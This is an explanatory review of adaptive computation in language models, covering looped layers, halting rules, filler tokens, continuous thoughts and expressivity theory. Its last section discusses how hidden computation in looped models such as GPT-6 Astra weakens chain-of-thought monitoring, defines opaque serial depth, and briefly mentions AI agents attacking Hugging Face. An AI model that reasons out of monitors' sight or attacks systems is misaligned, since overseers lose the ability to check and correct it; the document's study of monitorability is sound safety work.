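More iterations sometimes made models worse at predicting the next token within the prompts, where the true token is known. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro, trained with four iterations, predicted best at the third or fourth, and its accuracy on mathematics prompts fell from 60.5% to 58.0% by the sixth. Between the first and last iterations, the version tuned for reasoning changed 9.1% of predictions from right to wrong and 7.0% from wrong to right. Huginn's accuracy rose from 45.4% to 62.0% and never fell with more iterations. Olszowiec and colleagues stress that these results measure how well a model predicts the text of a prompt, not how well it solves the problem.

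### Why some tokens still gain

The early settling can be consistent with Ouro's large gains from later iterations, because the two results come from different text. Olszowiec and colleagues followed the top token in answers the models had written themselves. Wu and colleagues measured the loss on text by other writers, which contains more tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Prompt tokens also settled later than answer tokens in most of the models Olszowiec and colleagues studied. In addition, the loss can fall a great deal without changing the top token.

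Even if 76 to 89% of answer tokens settle at once, a 200-token answer still has 22 to 48 that don't, and these may include the ones that determine whether the answer is correct. Think-at-Hard (2025) trains a component to decide for each token whether to iterate further. Olszowiec and colleagues cite it for the finding that extra iterations can overwrite predictions that were already right, so stopping early on easy tokens can also protect correct predictions.

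The reported savings from newer training methods are modest. AdaPonderLM (2026) trains a gate for each iteration with a penalty on computation, and reuses the cache entries of tokens that have stopped. According to Wu and colleagues, AdaPonderLM reports about a tenth fewer iterations at comparable perplexity. They also describe the method in *Enabling dynamic computation in looped LMs* (Mishra and colleagues, 2026), which was slower than running four iterations for every token once 32 sequences shared a batch.

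Results for written solutions depend on how early the model stops. Schwethelm and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that Ouro's 1.4-billion-parameter model keeps its accuracy on GSM8K down to about 2.5 of its four iterations. In an engineering test published as a GitHub issue and cited by Pagadala, the same model lost 7.35 points at about 2.2 iterations. The two tests may differ in other ways, but a halting rule that preserves accuracy at one number of iterations could fail at a slightly lower one.

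How a problem's difficulty affects the computation each token needs also depends on the task. Popescu and colleagues used modular arithmetic, where the model has to complete the whole calculation before giving a single answer, and longer expressions needed more iterations. On competition mathematics, Olszowiec and colleagues found that the top token changed about as many times on the easiest problems as on the hardest. When a model writes out its solution, it can spread a hard problem over more tokens, each of which may be no harder than the tokens in an easy solution.

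These findings are compatible if most tokens gain little from extra iterations, a minority gain a lot, and the size of that minority depends on the model and the text. Testing this would require stopping tokens during generation, scoring complete answers, and comparing the result with equal iteration counts, shuffled counts, and a model trained for the smaller number of iterations. Wu and colleagues come closest to this test, but they measured how well their models predict text, and the models were too small to distinguish the methods using benchmark scores.

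## Extra tokens and extra layers: what each lets a model compute

Halting rules set how much computation each token gets. A model can also use more computation on a hard problem by processing more positions before it answers. The benefit depends on what fills those positions. In a chain of thought, they hold words the model generated. Filler or pause tokens, such as a row of dots, are the same for every question. Continuous thoughts are vectors that the system feeds back in place of words. Some models also divide text into units of varying length, so a text with more units gets more positions.

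In a 32-layer model with 100 extra positions, the longest path from question to answer looks like this:

| Extra positions | Path from question to answer | Layers in sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | question and 100 dots, side by side → layers 1–32 → answer | 32 |
| Chain of thought | question → layers 1–32 → word → layers 1–32 → word → … → answer | 3,232 |
| Continuous thoughts | question → layers 1–32 → vector → layers 1–32 → vector → … → answer | 3,232 |
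| More input units | question in 100 more pieces, side by side → layers 1–32 → answer | 32 |

At layer 20, a filler token such as a dot can read what earlier positions had computed by layer 19, but nothing from their later layers. Filler tokens therefore let the model do more computation in parallel at each layer without adding serial depth. This is true even if the model generates the dots itself, one per pass, because a dot carries no result from the last layer back to the first. A word or a vector can carry a result back, so the next pass can build on it.

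### Checking triples and following pointers

Suppose a model has to determine whether any three of 12 numbers add up to a multiple of 10. There are 220 triples, and each can be checked independently. With 220 filler tokens and a few layers, each filler position could fetch three numbers through attention and test their sum, and the answer position could then check whether any test succeeded. With 24 numbers there are 2,024 triples, which need more filler tokens but hardly any more layers. The model could also solve the problem with a chain of thought, but it would have to write out the checks one after another.

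Now suppose each line in a numbered list names another line, and the model has to start at line 1 and follow 100 of these pointers. Each lookup depends on the result of the previous one. With a chain of thought, the model writes down each line number it reaches, so each forward pass needs only one lookup. If a 32-layer model follows one pointer per layer without writing down any line numbers, it can follow at most 32 pointers, however many filler dots it is given.

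A cleverer method needs fewer layers. In the first round, the model looks up the line that each line points to and copies that line's pointer, so each line then points two steps ahead. The next two rounds extend this to four steps and then eight, and after seven rounds the model can combine jumps of 64, 32 and 4 to make 100. Filler tokens placed after the list can help because they can attend to all of it, while a line can't attend to the lines below it. But the seven rounds still have to happen in sequence, and the model has to learn the method during training.

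### What fixed depth rules out

Theorists describe these limits with classes of circuits. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits can solve with the same number of layers for every input length, gates that can take majority votes, and a total number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Most theorists believe, but haven't proved, that following paths through a graph and simulating some finite-state machines are outside TC⁰.

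Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the limit changes with the number of written steps. Two later papers by the same researchers cover padding, their term for filler, and looping: *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) and *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025). Together they give these results for an input of n tokens:

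| Extra resource | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| Polynomially many filler tokens | exactly TC⁰ |
| About log n written steps | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n written steps | at least every problem that a fixed-state machine can solve |
| Polynomially many written steps | exactly P, the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| About log n loops and polynomially many filler tokens | exactly TC¹, which includes finding paths in graphs |

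Filler tokens let a transformer solve every problem in TC⁰ but none outside it. Written steps let it solve more, because each generated token can record one step of another machine's computation. According to the overview *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the number of written steps can simulate any Turing machine, the standard model of a general computer.

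The construction for graphs uses both extra tokens and extra layers. For every triple of points i, k and j, the model uses one filler token to check whether it has already found paths from i to k and from k to j. Each loop doubles the length of the paths it has found. For 100 points, the model runs 17 opening layers, seven loops of two layers and one closing layer, or 32 layers in all, and uses 100³ = 1 million filler tokens. Chain of thought can solve the problem for n points in about n² steps, or around 10,000 here, ignoring constant factors. The looped model therefore does far more computation in total but needs far fewer sequential steps.

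Merrill and Sabharwal describe added depth as more efficient than chain of thought, because log n loops can solve problems that log n written steps probably can't. They compare the number of steps rather than the number of operations. Each loop takes more operations than a written step, because it processes every position again while a written step processes only one new position.

Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* that a looped model can simulate T steps of chain of thought in T loops. They treat chain of thought as a loop that produces one thought per iteration, whereas a looped transformer can update many positions at once. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a result that looped models can solve strictly more problems than chain of thought when each gets about log n iterations.

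These proofs use idealised transformers. In the constructions by Merrill and Sabharwal, an attention head reads only the highest-scoring positions, weighting ties equally. The number of bits per value grows with the logarithm of the input length, and each step can normalise a chosen part of the residual stream. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that padded models reach the same classes with ordinary softmax attention, if its sharpness can depend on the input length, and with wider residual streams. With a fixed number of bits per value, however, padding reaches only AC⁰, the class without majority votes, whose circuits can't tell whether most bits in a long list are ones.

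### What the theorems don't say about trained models

The limits apply to inputs of unbounded length, so a fixed number of layers may be enough when length is bounded. With the same graph construction, 32 layers can handle up to 128 points and 80 layers can handle about 2.1 billion. A theorem about TC⁰ therefore doesn't show that a real model will fail on a chain of 100 pointers.

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them. They can also be impractical, since searching a graph with 100 points would take a million filler tokens. The limits apply to the hardest cases of a problem, so a model may still answer most everyday questions correctly through shortcuts that fail on rare ones.

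Merrill and Sabharwal tested how closely trained transformers match the theory. They trained models on 100 million sequences of permutations of five objects to output the combined permutation at every position. They measured the longest sequence a model could handle with at least 95% accuracy, keeping the best of several training runs. In models of equal width, adding about 4.8 layers doubled that length, while doubling the width of six-layer models added only about seven tokens. The theory had predicted this difference, and the measured 4.8 layers per doubling is close to the four that the best construction needs. The models were small and trained on a single task chosen because it is hard to do in parallel, so language models may use their layers less efficiently.

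Saunshi and colleagues trained models on a task similar to the chain of pointers. The model reads 256 letters from an alphabet of four and has to hop backwards through the sequence 32 times, each time to an earlier occurrence of the current letter. Guessing would be right 25% of the time:

| Model | Stored layers | Layers run | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1 | 1 | 49.0% |
| One layer, looped six times | 1 | 6 | 99.5% |
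| Six distinct layers | 6 | 6 | 99.6% |

Since six layers were enough for 32 hops, the models can't have followed one pointer per layer. They probably learned something like the doubling method. Looping worked equally well on symbolic school mathematics, where a single layer scored 24.5% when applied once and 73.2% when looped eight times, the same as eight distinct layers. Looping suits these tasks because they need depth but little stored knowledge.

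### Thinking in words or in vectors

In a chain of thought, the model converts the last layer's output to a single token before the next pass begins. Coconut (Hao et al., 2024) skips this conversion. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) summarises the method as feeding the model's last hidden state directly back in as the next input embedding. The serial depth is the same as with written thoughts.

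Models need special training to use such vectors. Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on written solutions, then gradually replaced the written steps with continuous thoughts. With this method, GPT-2 solved 34.1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems, compared with 42.9% when it wrote out its reasoning and 16.5% when it answered directly. On ProsQA, which requires finding a path through a network of invented facts, it scored 97.0% with continuous thoughts and 77.5% with written reasoning. One possible reason is that a vector can represent several paths at once, while a word commits the model to one. Training with continuous thoughts is slower because each vector depends on the one before it, whereas a model can learn from all the words of a written solution in parallel.

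Vegesna and Dahal think extra layers are a better way to add steps of computation than extra tokens. They argue that writing a token discards most of the last layer's state and forces reasoning into language, which may not suit it. They still want to scale both, at least until researchers are good at putting a model's internal reasoning into words. They say frontier models still have around 100 layers, as GPT-3 did six years ago, while laboratories have scaled test-time reasoning by a factor of 10,000.

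A whole chain is less limited than the loss at each word suggests. A thousand words can carry up to 17,000 bits back to the first layer, and later tokens can also attend to the keys and values of earlier tokens in every layer. Choosing a word may also remove small errors that would otherwise build up in a vector. Extra layers would add the same amount of compute to every token unless the model had an exit or halting rule, whereas a model can write fewer words when a question is easy.

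### From pause tokens to filler

In 2023, Goyal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model with pause tokens, which have a learned embedding but no meaning. The model did better on eight of nine tasks when it processed these tokens before answering. It gained 18 percentage points on SQuAD, where the answer is in a given passage, but only one point on GSM8K. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) point out in *Reading Between the Dots* that adding pause tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

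Pfau, Merrill and Bowman tested plain dots in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). In one task, searching for matching triples, a 34-million-parameter transformer learned to use dots to solve lists it couldn't solve without them. The training had to include written solutions that split into parallel parts, so the model didn't discover this use of the dots by itself. Commercial models of the time, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with filler than without it. The researchers warned against assuming that larger models would also fail to benefit.

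Some larger models do benefit. Brauer and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, neither of which had training for filler, and put dots or counting sequences between the question and the answer:

| Task | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts, such as two atomic numbers | 21% → 24% | 27% → 35% |
| Give a letter of a name the model must recall | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Solve a system of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

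Filler dots placed before the question didn't help. Dots in that position can't attend to the question, which suggests that the model uses the dots to process the question.

The residual streams support this explanation. Brauer and colleagues found that the dots attended to the question, and that the answer position attended to the dots. When DeepSeek added two facts, the first appeared in the early dots, the second in later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. Brauer and colleagues also copied the dots' KV cache entries from one question to another that differed only in the fact to recall. With 100 dots, the source question's answer rose from about rank 96 to rank 11 among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. So the content of the dots influences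 the answer but rarely determines it alone.

The system of equations is a chain of calculations with few enough steps to fit within DeepSeek's layers. Without filler, the intermediate values appeared in different layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appeared at the same relative depths but were spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its solution, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. Filler seems to make an ordinary forward pass more reliable, rather than allowing a longer chain of calculations.

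### How widely filler helps

Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. They used ten worked examples per prompt and two tasks, nested arithmetic with five to seven operations and multiplication of four-digit numbers. These are six of the models:

| Model | Nested arithmetic | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
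| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6% → 14.1% | 77.0% → 82.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Filler tokens raised none of the seven open-weight models' scores on nested arithmetic by more than 1.5 points, but they raised four of the models' scores on multiplication by at least three. This would be expected if filler adds only parallel work, because a multiplication splits into partial products that can be computed at the same time, while each nested operation needs the result of the one inside it. However, Claude and Gemini gained on nested arithmetic, so the pattern doesn't hold for every model. Claude Opus 4.6 gained the most, 30 points, but researchers can't insert filler at the start of its answer through the API. Baherwani and colleagues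 warn that this may have affected which attempts were included in the result.

Extra computation also can't explain every gain from filler. When Baherwani and colleagues stopped the filler from attending to earlier tokens, some kinds still improved Qwen3-235B's multiplication on prompts without worked examples. The model couldn't have used that filler to work on the question, and they suggest that the filler shifted the model's attention or the positions of its tokens. The choice of filler words can matter too, since lists of animals or colours cut Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score to almost zero by causing the model to abandon the short answer format and write long outputs.

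*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) reports similarly uneven results on multiple-choice questions. Filler tokens raised accuracy by up to 12.4 percentage points, and smaller models gained the most. But using more than 64 padding tokens as filler severely lowered the scores of three of the four models.

Repeating the question also adds positions, and it has a clearer reason to work. A prompt's early tokens can't attend to later ones, but in a second copy every token can attend to the whole first copy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025), repetition improved the results of Gemini, GPT, Claude and DeepSeek models in 47 of 70 tests and worsened them in none. It had little or no effect when the models could reason in writing before answering, perhaps partly because reasoning models often repeat parts of the question anyway.

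Filler and repetition add little time because the system can process the extra tokens together with the prompt. Generating the same number of tokens takes about as much arithmetic and cache, but needs a separate pass for each one. Adding the same 100 dots to every question doesn't vary compute according to content. For that, the model would have to decide how many to use. Kimi K2.5 can at least produce its own filler. When Brauer and colleagues gave it examples and told it not to reason in words, it produced filler in 71% of attempts, and its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to as much as 45.8%.

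### Cutting text where it is hard to predict

A standard tokenizer divides text by a fixed vocabulary, so a predictable word ending can get a full forward pass of its own. The Byte Latent Transformer, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, works on bytes (roughly, single letters) and groups them into patches. A small model estimates the entropy of the next byte, which measures how uncertain it is, and a new patch begins when the entropy exceeds a threshold. A large transformer runs once per patch, while small networks convert bytes to patches and back.

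Take the 27 bytes of "Mozart was born in Salzburg". Suppose that the entropy exceeds 2 bits only before the "M" (4.0), the "o" of "Mozart" (2.6), the "w" (2.4), the "b" of "born" (2.8) and the "S" (3.0). With a threshold of 2 bits, the patches are

M | ozart␣ | was␣ | born in␣ | Salzburg

where ␣ marks a space. The large transformer runs five times instead of 27. If it needs 14 billion operations per run, that is 70 billion instead of 378 billion, plus the work of the small networks. With a threshold of 2.7 bits, only three patches remain: "Mozart was ", "born in " and "Salzburg".

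This is variable compute, since another text of 27 bytes could have more or fewer patches. It doesn't add sequential layers when the model processes input, and longer patches mean fewer sequential passes when it generates text. The rule uses only the bytes so far, so it also works during generation, unlike the ranking in Mixture-of-Depths. Entropy is an imperfect guide here, as it is for routers, because it also triggers the large transformer where more computation can't help. This wastes a pass but doesn't leave fewer passes for useful calculations.

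Meta's researchers trained versions with up to 8 billion parameters and reported that these models matched Llama 3 at equal training compute. With longer patches, the model could use up to 50% fewer operations to generate text, with slightly lower quality.

H-Net, which Hwang, Wang and Gu introduced in 2025, learns where to cut as part of its main training. It computes a query vector q from each byte's state and a key vector k from the previous byte's, and turns their similarity into the probability that a new chunk begins:

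p_t = (1 − cos(q_t, k_(t−1))) / 2

A chunk begins wherever p_t is at least 0.5, which means that the cosine is zero or negative. Suppose the cosine is −0.4 at the "S" of "Salzburg" and 0.6 at the following "a". The probabilities are then 0.7 and 0.2, so the "S" starts a chunk and the "a" continues it. If this happens at the start of every word, the sentence becomes

Mozart␣ | was␣ | born␣ | in␣ | Salzburg

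An extra term in the training loss steers the average chunk length towards a target, so the designer sets roughly how much compute a text gets on average and the network learns how to distribute it. A second stage can group the chunks into larger ones. Hwang and colleagues report that a model with one stage outperformed a standard transformer with a tokenizer at equal compute and data, and that one with more stages matched a standard transformer of twice its size.

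## Computation that leaves no text, and what it means for monitoring

When a model uses extra computation to write a chain of thought, people can read it, but extra layers and loops add no text to read. This difference became a safety question in September 2026, after a report that OpenAI had built its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, with looped layers.

### What is known about Astra

About two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied on X that the depth of the computation graph in the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka, who quotes the statement, considers recurrent depth highly likely but points out that Pachocki didn't confirm it. A model with extra ordinary layers and no recurrence would fit the statement equally well.

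Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model …*, treats the looping as established and reports that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use. But the statement Raschka quotes doesn't mention loops or recurrence, and in November Sheffield and colleagues still attributed the looped design only to "some reporting".

The number of loops is also unconfirmed. The blog Astral Codex Ten assumes two to four, which is an outsider's inference. None of these accounts shows that the number varies between tokens, so if Astra does loop, it may loop the same number of times for every token, as most released looped models do.

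Even the factor of two is hard to interpret, because OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth. Astra could be no deeper than GPT-4. But Sheffield and colleagues think the models just before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

### Why unwritten steps matter

Developers use automated monitors to check a model's chain of thought for signs of unauthorised actions. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), this can be far more effective than monitoring only the model's actions and outputs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that the written reasoning was one of the few ways to reconstruct how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

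Monitors that read a model's text can't see the computation between two tokens. In an ordinary transformer, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps fit into that gap, so a long enough chain of reasoning has to pass through text. Looping raises the limit. A looped model still produces a token after its last iteration and can write a chain of thought like any other model, although Kahn writes that its only natural-language output is its final answer.

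The least certain part of the concern is whether a model would use the longer gap for reasoning that it now has to write down. Raschka reports that Huginn's score on a common-sense benchmark levelled off after about eight iterations, while its mathematics and programming scores improved with more, so loops seem to help with tasks that people solve in steps. He also describes the full-bandwidth transformer, a design from August 2026 that feeds the last layer's state into the next forward pass along with the new token. A 1-billion-parameter version wrote shorter solutions to competition mathematics problems without losing accuracy, but the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, and the researchers didn't check whether a model with additional ordinary layers would also have written less.

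### Opaque serial depth

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had proposed a measure of this limit in March 2026. They mark certain points in a computation as interpretable, such as the prompt and the tokens that the model writes. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps that doesn't pass through a marked point:

opaque serial depth = the largest value of Depth(f_u) over all marked points u

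Here f_u is the function that computes u from earlier marked points. In an ordinary transformer every token is a marked point, so a chain of thought of any length doesn't increase the opaque depth. The upper bounds for Gemma 3, from 4,490 to 11,662 steps, are therefore also upper bounds on its opaque depth.

Looping all the layers multiplies the depth by the number of iterations. Continuous thoughts multiply it by the number of thoughts, provided that nobody counts these vectors as interpretable. For a model of OLMo 2 7B's shape with a context of 4,096 tokens, the formula from Sheffield and colleagues gives:

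| How the model reasons | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| 1,000 written tokens, layers run once | 2,464 |
| 1,000 written tokens, layers run twice | 4,928 |
| 1,000 written tokens, layers run 32 times | 78,848 |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts, layers run once | about 2.5 million |

Among open models that write out their chain of thought, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000, and they would be surprised if any closed one had more than twice that. Two loops are a modest change on this scale compared with continuous thoughts, but depth has grown so slowly in open models that even a doubling would equal years of ordinary scaling.

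When the number of iterations varies between tokens, Sheffield and colleagues consider the maximum used in practice the most important figure. Suppose 99% of tokens run two iterations and 1% run 64. The average of 2.62 iterations per token is a good measure of compute use, but the opaque depth must be calculated from the full 64 iterations.

The KV cache can affect opaque depth even more than the number of iterations does. If a token's first iteration can read what the previous token computed in its last one, a result can pass through all the iterations of successive tokens without becoming text, so the opaque depth grows with the length of the text. Sheffield and colleagues point out that the Huginn paper proposes a form of cache sharing with this effect. Reusing the cache entries of a token that halted early doesn't have this effect, as long as later tokens read those entries only at the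 iteration that produced them or a deeper one.

The result also depends heavily on which points count as interpretable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a whole block of text over several steps and passes vectors as well as tokens from one step to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) gives an upper bound of 608,016 on its opaque depth if these intermediate states are uninterpretable, which is 28.6 times the figure for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If they are interpretable, the bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 figure.

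To leave less room for judgement, Sheffield and colleagues count a token as interpretable only if it got its meaning from pre-training on material that people can understand, developers haven't added new kinds of output, and they haven't modified the model to treat its tokens as a different kind of data. Anyone with the design and the training plan can check this before training starts. But the measure doesn't account for what ordinary training does to the text, so a chain of thought that has become garbled still counts as interpretable, and a model that writes almost nothing can have a low opaque depth.

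### Looped layers and distinct layers

The main reply to the alarm over Astra is that a looped model warrants the same concern as an ordinary model of equal depth. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its middle two layers three times. Each token goes through eight layers, so the model has no more room for unwritten steps than one with eight distinct layers. Few people objected when developers made models deeper by adding distinct layers.

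At equal depth, looped layers followed chains of pointers as well as distinct layers did, so treating the two as equally concerning seems about right for reasoning in steps. One could argue for less concern about looped layers because they predict text less well than distinct layers at the same depth.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Sheffield's co-authors, accepted that the current depth matters but worried about how easily it could change. A company could train a model to use many loops, run only a few for now, and raise the number later. Adding distinct layers requires training a larger model, whereas adding loops may take only a changed setting or a little more training. Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research also feared that OpenAI's example would start a race towards deeper loops. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar point to Pachocki. According to Kahn, he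 wrote that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and he called for an industry standard with technical specifications.

The number of loops a model can usefully run varies. Huginn can run 64, twice its average in training, but Ouro's predictions got worse beyond its usual four. Astral Codex Ten points out another limit: on a fixed budget, a model that uses more computation per token can write fewer tokens. This makes running hundreds of loops for every token unattractive. A good halting rule would weaken this limit, because a developer could set a very high maximum that only a few tokens would reach.

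The people on both sides of the dispute had largely agreed a year earlier, when they wrote the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) together (TNW, 2026). The paper warned that the ability to monitor written reasoning may be fragile and recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

Astra's written reasoning was less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a monitor model read the reasoning another model had written during a task and answered a question about what that model had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. Averaged over the tests, the monitor did worse with Astra than with Sol at most lengths of reasoning.

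OpenAI attributes most of the difference to shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence a monitor needs. Some chains were empty or nearly empty. When Astra wrote more, the gap mostly closed but persisted in a few test settings. Monitors that saw only the model's actions did better with Astra than with Sol, though in some settings this reflected quirks of the tests.

OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in controllability, meaning how well Astra follows instructions about the form of its reasoning. It does not say the same about monitorability there, but Pachocki wrote that monitorability is declining "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Tomek Korbak, also of OpenAI, said that the company was still investigating the reasons, according to The Stack. Sheffield and colleagues consider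 the public evidence consistent with greater depth being a significant factor.

These accounts can be reconciled, because "shorter reasoning" describes how the text changed but not why Astra writes less. OpenAI itself mentions a reduced "necessity" to put reasoning into words, and the UK AI Security Institute found strong signs of this. Without written reasoning, Astra could solve half of the competition mathematics problems that take humans 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

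More layers or loops could produce such a gain, but so could better training of the same number of layers. Raschka thinks general capability is the more likely explanation for shorter reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses 80% more tokens than Sol at similar performance, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it uses fewer. If Astra does loop, OpenAI could test the role of depth directly by running the model with fewer iterations and measuring how much it writes and how well monitors perform, but outsiders can't run that test.

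### Decoding the iterations

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought. One such method, available in looped models, is to decode the state after each iteration. Olszowiec and colleagues point out that every iteration ends at the same place in the network as the final one. The model's usual output path can therefore read the state directly, without the logit lens's approximation.

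This works best if training made the early iterations usable, as it did in Ouro and Huginn. But even Huginn is hard to interpret. Olszowiec and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Huginn's readouts oscillated, depended on which layer of the loop the researchers decoded, and revealed no clear hidden chain of thought.

A readout is also much less informative than a written explanation. Suppose the top tokens after four iterations on "17 × 24 =" are 400, 398, 408 and 408. They show that the prediction settled at the third iteration, but not whether the model multiplied 17 by 20 and by 4, corrected an estimate or recalled the product. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make the general point that a single interpretable node is a snapshot of a computation and falls far short of explaining the algorithm. A chain of thought often does serve as an explanation, because models learned to reason from text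 in which people explain themselves. (It isn't guaranteed to be faithful either.)

Written tokens, unlike readouts, are also part of the computation, because the next forward pass takes them as input. In a loop, the next iteration receives the whole vector and the decoded token is only a by-product, so nothing forces the important content into the part that people can read. For similar reasons, Sheffield and colleagues doubt that methods for reading internal states can fully replace written reasoning, and they expect these methods to become less effective as models grow.

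### Recording where the iterations went

If a model varies its depth, its operator can record how many iterations it runs for each token. This record takes one small number per token and could show a monitor where to look first. For example, if the model ran the maximum number of iterations for 200 tokens in a 10,000-token chain of thought, an auditor could start by decoding those 200 positions. This doesn't work for a model that runs two iterations for every token, because the counts are all the same.

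Current halting rules would make the iteration count a noisy guide. In tests by Olszowiec and colleagues, the LoopUS gate signalled a stop 16.6 iterations after the top token had settled, and Ouro's gate was also late. A high count can come from a gate that signals late or from a token that is hard to predict, such as the name of someone's favourite colour. The number of loops barely changed with the difficulty of a mathematics problem.

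It may be more useful to record where the decoded prediction changed after the first iteration. In six of the eight models, this would flag between 11% and 24% of answer tokens, and it would work even if every token ran the same number of iterations. Many of the changes might be in wording rather than reasoning, and computation that matters only for later tokens might not change the prediction at all. Olszowiec and colleagues didn't test whether either kind of record helps a monitor catch anything it would otherwise miss.
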